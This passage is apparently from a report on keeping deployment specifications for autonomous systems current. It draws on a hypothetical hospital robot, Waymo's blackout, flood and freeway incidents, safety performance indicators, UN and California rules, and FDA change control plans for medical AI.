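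The method was also good at leaving gaps in the permitted range. For one forbidden region, a simpler method that uses the convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points) wrongly accepted 55% of test conditions. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region.

The main danger is that the records show what has happened, whether or not it was acceptable. Every stored point has a combined score of exactly 1, so a condition that the engineers have stored as valid is inside the ODD at any threshold. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the data stay inside the ODD and that valid conditions missing from the data stay outside it. They have not tested the method with wrongly labelled records or when conditions change between development and use, which is when someone would need to revise a specification.

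Automatic updates would make this worse. Suppose the robot works under the emergency lamps on a wet floor, and the method gives the condition a score of 0.2 and raises an alarm. Nobody responds, and the run goes into next month's data as an ordinary delivery. The same condition then scores 1 and the alarm stops, so the specification has widened because people ignored a warning. To prevent this, the makers should store a new condition as valid only after someone has examined the evidence and approved it. They can still use the method to suggest conditions for review.

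### Automatic revision

Weyns and Andersson (2023) go further in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution* and propose that systems extend their own ODDs while running, because they expect computing systems to become too complex for people to keep revising. In their example, a network of battery-powered sensors can send 30 packets of data a second, but its owners ask for 40. The system searches a catalogue of software and finds a radio module whose data sheet lists a rate of up to 50. It tests the module in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and installs it if the results are good enough. Human guidance is optional. Weyns and Andersson call parts of the design speculative, and they have not built it.

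In the sensor example, people choose the target, but when the system responds to an unexpected condition, it takes the target from the data sheet of whatever component it has found. The component's supplier would partly decide which conditions were acceptable. This might be tolerable when the worst result is lost packets, but not when a robot is working among patients.

da Silva Oliveira and colleagues accept full automation when a system has to respond quickly, but want developers to control changes to the design. A reasonable compromise is to let a system restrict itself automatically and to require human approval before it does more. SAVE, a method in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026), works by restriction. It stops the system when it detects a situation outside the ODD. It then removes the most critical situations one at a time, recalculating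 the risks after each, until it can verify that the system's controller is safe. Restriction has risks too, as when twenty robots all stop in the same corridor.

### Comparing scores across versions

The hospital robot's old test suite had 1,000 runs spread evenly over eight cells, and the robot completed 94.5% of those deliveries. The makers now add the 600 emergency runs on dry floors. The robot completed 98% of these and gave up on the rest without bumping into anything. Some months later, they test new software on the enlarged suite:

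| | Original 1,000 runs | 600 emergency runs | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94.5% | 98% | 95.8% |
| New software | 93.0% | 98% | 94.9% |

The new software is worse than the old on the original runs and no better on the added ones. Its overall score is still higher, at 94.9% compared with 94.5% in the old report, because the added runs are all on dry floors and make the suite easier. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the makers should run both software versions on the new suite and publish the results for each cell.

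The original runs can serve as an anchor set for detecting changes in the product, similar to the one Li used to monitor a judge. Because both versions are tested on the same cases, the makers can count how many results changed. If 25 deliveries that used to succeed now fail and 10 that used to fail now succeed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

An anchor set gradually becomes less representative, and developers may tune the product to it, so they also need newer tests. When they replace the anchor set, they should run both the old and new sets for at least one release so that they can link the two series of scores.

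The makers should retire a test when its condition can no longer occur, or when developers have used it so much in training that it measures little beyond the effect of that training. If the stored answer has become wrong, as with the 30-day returns period, they should remove the test from the score at once and add a corrected one under a new name. A test that every version passes may still be worth running occasionally, because a later change could break what it checks. The makers should keep retired tests and their results in case the condition returns.

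### Review dates and triggers

A review on a fixed date is easy to plan and audit. But if changes are equally likely throughout the year, an annual review will come six months after a change on average. A trigger can prompt a review on the day of the change, but only for changes that someone has listed in advance. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants asked whether events, dates or both should determine when to monitor a system, a question the paper treats as unresolved.

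The hospital probably needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. The most useful trigger would be advance notice, with anyone planning to change the lighting, floors or lifts required to tell the robot's makers before work starts. The makers would then have learned about the emergency lamps before the first power cut. Other triggers could be a drift alarm, a collision or a software update. The makers should set the thresholds for a review in advance, because after an alarm the people who would have to pay for the review have a reason to call the change harmless.

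The makers can then use a scheduled review to look for what the triggers missed. They could examine a sample of runs that fit no category well and ask porters what has changed. ASAM states that an ODD should be valid throughout a vehicle's lifetime, but in changing surroundings it will stay valid only if someone keeps revising it.

### Who decides

Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues asked who should monitor a system, who should fix problems, and "who can act" on the findings. The hospital knew about the lamps but not how they would affect the robot's camera, while the makers understood the camera but didn't know about the lamps. A workable arrangement is for the makers to maintain the specification and for the hospital to have the power to restrict the robot's use immediately. Both should have to approve any widening of the specification, ideally along with an assessor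 who gains nothing from a sale. Medical device regulators can also approve some kinds of change in advance.

Commercial pressure makes this separation important. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that developers have an incentive to move fast and little incentive to report incidents. Editing a specification is an easy way to improve a score without improving the product.

For example, the makers could remove wet floors from the specification. Wet floors account for a fifth of runs, and excluding them would raise the robot's reported success rate from 97.2% to 99%. If the robot went on delivering over wet floors, its actual success rate would still be 97.2%. If it stopped at wet floors, it would complete only about 79% of the deliveries. Narrowing a specification can be the right decision, and *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*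 (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, 2024) describes how to specify an ODD by finding unsafe areas and excluding them. But the makers should publish the share of runs excluded alongside the success rate, keep the failures on record, and check the logs to confirm that the robot stays off wet floors.

Widening a specification without evidence can be harder to notice when the makers redefine an existing value instead of adding a new one. For example, they could rename "night" as "dark" and define it to include emergency lighting. The specification would still have eight cells, and the old night tests would appear to cover emergency lighting. To catch this, reviewers should ask which old results a new definition would extend to untested conditions.

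## Vehicles and robots

The hospital robot and its emergency lamps are hypothetical, but Waymo's driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco during a real power cut on 20 December 2025. The public record is unusually detailed because Waymo had to answer questions from a state regulator and the city.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. When a car's software has low confidence that the car can go, it sends a confirmation request to a person in a remote operations centre and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)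 reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion.

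Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard about blocked emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

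At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### Many dark signals at once

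Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios, "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Waymo had prepared for dark signals. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well. The result would have been accurate for that car, but it would not have shown how long the car would wait when hundreds of others were also sending requests for help.

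Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so the following figures are invented. Suppose ten people, each taking 30 seconds per request, can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If 600 requests arrive in an hour, almost no cars wait. Even at 1,100 an hour, the average wait is less than half a minute. But at 1,400 an hour, the queue grows by 200 every hour. After 55 minutes, about 180 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait about nine minutes. The stationary cars also worsen the traffic, which may lead to more requests.

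This would explain why earlier, smaller outages gave no warning. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation rules out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. The coverage had gone out of date partly because the fleet had grown, which could happen without any change to the signals or the software.

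The deployment specification therefore also needed to include at least the number of signals dark at the same time and the number of requests per remote worker. A list that includes only "dark signal" treats one broken light and a citywide blackout as the same condition. Waymo's public accounts don't show whether its tests had ever included a citywide blackout.

Waymo has since added something close to both factors. Staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so that they ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. These changes are sensible, but the first affects how far the old evidence applies, because the cars made those 7,000 crossings under rules that let them ask for help more readily. To support the new rules, Waymo would have to look separately at the crossings where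 the car decided by itself.

A blackout marker also solves the problem only for blackouts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor asked the state for standards covering both major events and emergencies. Crowds, street closures and earthquakes could all put many cars in difficulty at once while the traffic signals are working.

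### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to check a safety case against field experience using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is wrong as it stands, and the developers have to review the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

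Suppose a robotaxi company claims that a car waiting for confirmation will not block traffic for long. The claim depends on people answering quickly, so the company specifies that at least 99% of answers should arrive within 30 seconds. Its indicator is the number of late answers among the last 200 requests. It expects no more than two on average and sets the threshold at ten. If exactly 1% of answers were late, independently of one another, about one in 25,000 batches of 200 requests would reach the threshold.

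In the invented blackout, the wait for an answer exceeds 30 seconds about three minutes after demand rises to 1,400 requests an hour. After that, every answer is late, so the count reaches ten about a minute later. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

A count of dark signals would measure an earlier step and could have given much more warning, because Waymo knew of dark signals five hours before the surge. The company could set the threshold at the largest number its remote staff have shown they can handle. Its new alert counts requests, so it is still likely to respond later than a count of dark signals would. Crashes per million miles, the usual measure of road safety, would have been little use here because the main harm was obstruction.

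An indicator can cross its threshold because the system has changed, not its surroundings. In September 2025, Waymo's monitoring of its cars in service found one that had slowed for a school bus and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a correction in November. School buses had not changed, so the specification needed no new condition. Running an anchor set of school-bus tests on both software versions might have caught the fault before release.

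### What standards and rules require after release

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when fog limits what a sensor can detect. It calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field and to reassess the risk when they learn of new hazards. ISO 34503, the standard on writing operational design domains (ODDs), does not cover monitoring. Both standards and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

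In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted identical binding rules on automated driving under two treaties. An official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, as CTV News reported. United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July and then circulated it to the members of one of the treaties. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and must continuously monitor and report the vehicle's performance after release.

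The rules depend heavily on this reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This seems right for a product whose conditions keep changing, because a manufacturer can pass a fixed test once and learn nothing more from it.

However, the drafters have not finished the parts that matter most for keeping a specification up to date. According to the status document in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, they had settled guidance on report templates and safety performance indicators but were still working on how to measure driving outside the ODD and how to turn field reports into new test scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance and a common taxonomy for describing ODDs among the future topics. The first version addresses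 neither, so a regulator reading reports under it could find it hard to compare two companies' ODDs or to foresee a problem like the queue in San Francisco.

The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report specified data from the vehicles' use to the authorities that approved them, under rules published on EUR-Lex. In the United States, much of the control comes from recalls and state permits. California adopted rules in April 2026 that strengthen oversight and enforcement, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

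California's utilities commission has also asked whether companies should have to submit a new attestation when they change their ODD in a way that materially affects passenger safety plans, for example by moving onto freeways. Waymo opposed such a requirement. The attestation was meant to ensure that a new fleet had experience of Californian roads before it carried passengers, and Waymo argued that an established company already has that experience. It also opposed having to publish later ODD changes through the commission, because the state's motor-vehicle department (DMV) already describes each company's ODD on its website.

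Waymo is right that a form that only confirms 30 days of driving would add little. But experience on city streets is weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform on freeways, so a change of road type is a good reason to ask for some new evidence. Waymo's record on freeways in 2026 supports this.

### Floods and freeway construction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026) came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow its whole fleet's "approved scope of operation", excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the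 report in May.

This is a good example of an interim restriction. Waymo had not yet solved the problem, but it owned every affected car and could narrow the ODD within hours. Floods still caused trouble after the restriction, and Waymo paused its Bay Area service on 18 November when heavy rain flooded streets there. It had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The April exclusion applied to faster roads, so the company may have fitted it too narrowly to the incident that prompted it.

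The freeway case took longer and involved more revisions. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on 16 June. It began restoring freeway service on 25 June.

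On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not stopped (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

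"Construction zone" was evidently too broad a category. A car can enter one by a closed ramp or through a gap between cones, and a list of planned closures helps more with the ramp than with the gap. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo had evidence about only one of these ways in. It could easily repeat this mistake after the November incidents by adding only tests that resemble Route 101. Waymo would do better to list the ways into a closed lane, the kinds of marking, and the other hazards a car might have to handle at the same time, and then test combinations of them.

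### Expansion to new cities

Both kinds of failure could probably have occurred in either Phoenix or the Bay Area, so the incidents are weak evidence that cities differ. The stronger lesson is that a fix tested against one city's incidents did not cover what happened in another. This matters because the areas where robotaxis may operate are growing quickly. On 14 August 2026, California's utilities commission approved an application that Waymo had filed in January (CPUC, 2026). According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the approval extends to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with preparations in San Diego.

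Some evidence does carry over. If a car brakes well for pedestrians in daylight in one city, it will probably do so in the next, and the company can reweight its old results for a different mix of rain, darkness and traffic. The difficulty lies in the conditions that the first city did not have. Suppose a car needs rescuing on 0.1% of trips in the old city, after reweighting for the new one, but 5% of trips in the new city involve something untested, such as a tramway or a local style of road marking. If the car needs rescuing on 2% of those, the overall rate is

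0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

This is nearly double the old rate, and more than half of it comes from a twentieth of the trips.

Many conditions that affect a taxi service also cannot be seen from the car, such as how the city announces road closures, how firefighters reach the company, where a stalled car can wait, and how many people are available to fetch it. A company with excellent evidence about its cars' driving may have almost none about these conditions. Before launch, it should compare the two cities factor by factor, drive in the new one with trained staff on board, and rehearse an emergency with the local authorities. Smart Cities Dive quotes a paper, co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley before the blackout, that proposes requiring companies to take part in such simulations. Koopman, speaking to Axios, also suggested mock disaster drills.

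The new UN rules make the problem larger. Under one of the two treaties, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, CTV News reported. This saves manufacturers from repeating tests, but the roads on which a vehicle was approved may differ from those where its buyers use it. Reports from vehicles in service will have to provide the missing information about those roads.

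### Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes

Cities publish notices of at least some roadworks, and Waymo has to file recall reports, but there is usually no public record when a warehouse moves its shelves or a family buys a puppy. The robot's makers may never hear of the change. If the robot then fails, the owner may simply stop using it.

Tests suggest that even modest changes can matter. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests, a robot arm completed its task in 54% of the altered scenes. The tests do not show how often such changes occur in a real warehouse, or how well the arm would cope with several at once. A buyer would need to know both to predict the arm's performance after a year of small alterations.

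A robot can help keep the missing record of its deployment conditions. Many mobile robots build a map as they move, so their makers can log how much of the floor plan differs from the map used in testing. They could revise the specification when, say, 10% of a warehouse's aisles have changed. The warehouse's stock-control software can also report new kinds of package, and shift schedules show when more people will be present. Hospitals have similar records of building work and ward moves.

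Conditions in homes are harder to track, because nobody keeps a log of where the chairs are, and a family may reasonably not want a company to have one. The makers could have the robot process its map at home and send only a summary, such as the number of blocked doorways. They would then not have the original sensor readings, which they might need to add a factor to the specification later. Asking the owner for permission to keep a recording after a failure is a reasonable compromise, although these recordings would not show the makers new conditions in which the robot succeeds.

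The number of homes also matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the makers have 500 runs from each of 20 homes. One home has a dog gate across the kitchen doorway, and the robot has met it 40 times. The ordinary Good–Turing estimate uses conditions that occurred in exactly one run, so the gate does not raise it. The estimate might give a missing mass of 0.4%, but this is only the chance of meeting a new condition on the next run in those same homes.

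To estimate how often runs in a new home will be in unrecorded conditions, the makers should leave out each of the 20 homes in turn and calculate what share of its runs were in conditions that none of the other 19 had. If the average share is 6%, they should expect about 6% of runs in a similar new home to be in unrecorded conditions, which is fifteen times the first estimate. This works only if the 20 homes are a fair sample of future customers' homes, and early customers' homes rarely are. A taxi company could do the same calculation with cities, but an average over five or ten cities would be very rough.

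### Adapting the domain or stopping at its edge

A robot that leaves its ODD can stop, or it can carry on under tighter limits. Stopping is simple to specify and test, and is usually the better choice when the robot is somewhere harmless and nobody knows what has changed. But as the blackout showed, a taxi that stops in the middle of a junction avoids a risky crossing and creates an obstruction. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues that the definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state that a car should reach when it cannot continue, needs a minimum standard. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* focuses on what the car does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, its classification as highly automated is correct, but a pause in a traffic lane is much harder to defend.

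In an adaptive ODD, the permitted conditions depend on how well the system can currently see, steer and brake. Waymo's flood controls are a simple version, because the area in which the cars may drive shrinks when the risk of flooding rises. The hospital robot could adapt its speed in a similar way. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a*, it needs this distance to stop:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

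At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 1.9 metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time if it detects a person three metres away. If it could detect a person only a metre away under the emergency lamps, it would have to slow down to 1 metre per second. If a wet floor also halved its braking, the limit would be about 0.8 metres per second. These limits leave no margin, so a real robot would have to go slower.

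An adaptive rule based on visibility could have protected people under the lamps before anyone added "emergency lighting" to the specification, because the rule does not require the condition to be named. It still relies on the robot's estimate of how far it can see, and in dim light a robot that detects nobody may be in an empty corridor or may be missing the people in it. The makers can reduce this danger by measuring light directly and testing how far the robot detects people at each light level. Conditions such as glare or smoke can still affect detection without affecting the light reading.

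Adaptation also increases testing, because the makers have to test the robot at each speed it may choose and during changes between speeds. The robot can tighten its limits and relax them again by itself, but only within the range that people have approved. At the edge of that range it still has to stop, and the specification should state where. For a fleet, it should also state how many robots can stop there at once. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

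## Medical devices

The maker of a medical AI program usually sells it to hospitals it doesn't run, whereas Waymo owns its cars and runs the service. Those hospitals buy equipment, admit patients and change their procedures without asking the maker, and may not realise that a change affects the program. The program's deployment specification consists mainly of an intended use, a patient population and a list of compatible equipment, and it can go out of date in one hospital while staying accurate in another.

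### What changes around a medical model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI software. According to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a model's performance can change after release because of clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, healthcare infrastructure and user behaviour.

A program can become less useful when the problem it detects becomes rarer, even if it reads each image as well as before. Suppose a program checks chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes and moves an X-ray up the radiologist's queue if the tube looks misplaced. It flags 92% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flags 5% of correctly placed ones. If 3% of tubes are misplaced, 1,000 X-rays produce about 28 correct flags and 49 false ones, so 36% of the flags are correct. If better training for nurses then reduces misplaced tubes to 1%, the same number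 of X-rays will produce about 9 correct flags and 50 false ones, so only 16% will be correct.

Records can change without any change in the patients. In October 2015, American hospitals replaced a system of about 14,000 diagnosis codes with one of almost 70,000. Any model that relied on the old codes would have stopped receiving them, and someone would probably have noticed quickly. A gradual change is harder to notice, such as staff recording a diagnosis more and more often, perhaps because insurers pay more for it. The model then overestimates how sick the patients are.

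Doctors also revise what counts as a disease. In 2016, an international group redefined sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some patients who met the old definition did not meet the new one, so the right answer changed for the same input, as with the shop's returns policy.

Clinicians adapt to the program as well. Radiologists who get used to the feeding-tube program may leave unflagged X-rays until the end of the day. The 8% of misplaced tubes that it misses would then go unnoticed for longer than before the hospital bought it. Testing the program alone would not reveal this delay.

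### Why patients' outcomes are a poor alarm

A hospital could compare each prediction with what later happened to the patient, but some outcomes take years to appear. Statistical methods can reduce the number of outcomes needed for monitoring, but not the wait for each one. If a model estimates the risk of cancer over the next five years, nobody can fully check the estimates it makes in 2026 until 2031.

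A successful warning also changes the outcome that it predicted. Suppose a model warns staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The hospital's records will depend on how well staff respond:

| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Apparent share of deteriorations flagged | Apparent share of flags that were correct |
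|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| Three quarters | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but it appears to get worse as staff save more patients. If staff later tire of the warnings and ignore them, its apparent performance will recover while more patients deteriorate. A monitor tracking the error rate would therefore raise an alarm when care improved and stop when care got worse.

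Retraining on these records can damage the model, because they include patients who were at high risk but did well thanks to treatment. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They kept the share of deaths that the models predicted at 90%. After a single retraining, the models' specificity, the share of survivors they correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. Models that predicted deaths also lost between 8% and 15% of their specificity if the researchers built them after a model for kidney injury was in use. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers simulated treatment, but the mechanism should apply to any model whose warnings lead to treatment that improves outcomes.

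A hospital can reduce the problem by recording when each warning appeared, whether anyone saw it and what they did. It could also withhold warnings for a random sample of patients and compare outcomes, but this is hard to justify once staff believe the warnings save lives. If a program reads images, experts can check a sample of them within days. They should not see the program's output first, because they may repeat its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.

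According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after sale, the FDA's database of adverse event reports cannot capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event. If a program's sensitivity at detecting tubes falls from 92% to 85%, each additional missed tube looks like an ordinary miss.

### Drift in real hospitals

COVID-19 changed hospitals' patient populations within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily warnings from a widely used sepsis model rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with a warning rose from 9% to 21%.

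A hospital can count warnings the same day, without waiting for outcomes, and if the count doubles, that is a good reason for a review. But the count doesn't show whether the model got worse. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra warnings may have been right. Even correct warnings can overload staff who planned for half as many.

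In *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. The X-rays changed detectably, but the accuracy of the model classifying them stayed about the same. The model needed no urgent repair, but its specification needed a new entry because nobody had tested the model on patients with COVID-19 before release.

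In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They looked for harmful shifts in demographics, type of hospital, source of admission and laboratory tests. Their monitor detected shifts without data on patients' outcomes. Adapting a model to a different type of hospital raised its score by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Retraining the model when the monitor detected drift also improved its performance during the pandemic.

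This is encouraging for hospitals that can't wait for outcomes. But the records were historical, so no doctor had acted on the models' predictions. A hospital that retrained a model already in use would also have to deal with the feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

When a medical model's conditions change, its maker may want to update it. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific future changes together with the original device. Congress provided for such plans in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). *FDA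 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance's purpose as allowing updates without a new application for each covered change.

A plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
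- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release it and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a maker compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could each pass while the device lost ten points in total. Comparing every version with the original prevents this, which is also why an anchor set should stay fixed.

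### Adding an X-ray machine

The FDA considers some changes suitable for a plan, such as adding new makes and models of imaging equipment. In one of its hypothetical examples, the maker of a feeding-tube program wants to extend it to more X-ray machines. The numbers below are invented to show what this might involve.

In the description of modifications, the maker limits the change to machines that produce the same kind of digital image above a stated resolution. In the protocol, it promises to collect X-rays from several hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists will locate each tube without seeing the program's output. The program passes if the maker can show, at a one-sided 5% significance level, that the program's sensitivity is less than five percentage points lower on the new machine than on the old ones.

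If the true sensitivity is *p* on both machines and the permitted loss is δ, an 80% chance of passing requires about this many misplaced tubes from each:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

With *p* = 0.92 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 364. If 3% of tubes are misplaced, the maker needs about 12,000 X-rays from the new machine. A hospital that takes 40 such X-rays a day would need ten months to collect them, so the maker will probably have to combine data from several hospitals. The maker also has to check that false flags have not become more common, which is easier because correctly placed tubes are plentiful.

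The maker can't save time by running a small test, because finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the machines are equivalent. With 50 misplaced tubes from each machine, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would miss a real fall in sensitivity from 92% to 82% about two-thirds of the time.

The main risk for the impact assessment to address is that the program will miss a tube in a patient's lung, and staff will start feeding through it before a radiologist sees the X-ray. The maker also has to consider how this change interacts with others in the plan. For example, if the plan includes retraining the program on pictures from the new machine, the retraining may reduce performance on the old machines.

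If the program passes, the maker adds the machine to the labelling, tells users and documents the change, and does not need a new submission. The deployment specification then has a new value with its own test evidence. If the program fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA allows another test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted files. This is reasonable, but a maker that looked for such causes only after failures would pass too often.

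Manufacturers have used these plans on real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

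### What still needs a new submission

The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube checker | More X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Skin-lesion analyser | More smartphones with adequate cameras | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
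| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different standard |

The last row is important because the FDA authorises both the change and the method of testing it, so a maker that follows the plan for only one of them has departed from it. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, as does extending a device to patients outside its intended population. Minor changes that would never have needed a submission remain exempt.

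### Changes that the maker did not foresee

The FDA authorises changes to the device under these plans, but the hospital may change in ways the maker never considered. Suppose the hospital starts placing feeding tubes with an electromagnetic sensor, and X-rays only the patients whose sensor readings are unclear. The X-ray machines and the program stay the same, but the easy cases are no longer X-rayed. Many of the remaining patients have unusual anatomy or have had surgery. The program may do much worse on them, and the maker has no planned update to apply because it doesn't know about the new procedure.

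A plan can still help. The FDA suggests data drift as one possible trigger for retraining, and asks makers how they will keep their data relevant as equipment, clinical practice and patients change. A maker that has planned to retrain on new data from the intended population could do so for the new mix of patients, but someone first has to notice the drift and learn about the sensor. If the best remedy is to add the sensor reading as an input, and the plan doesn't include it, the maker will probably need a new submission.

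Meanwhile, the hospital should have its radiologists read these X-rays without relying on the program's order.

### How many devices have a plan

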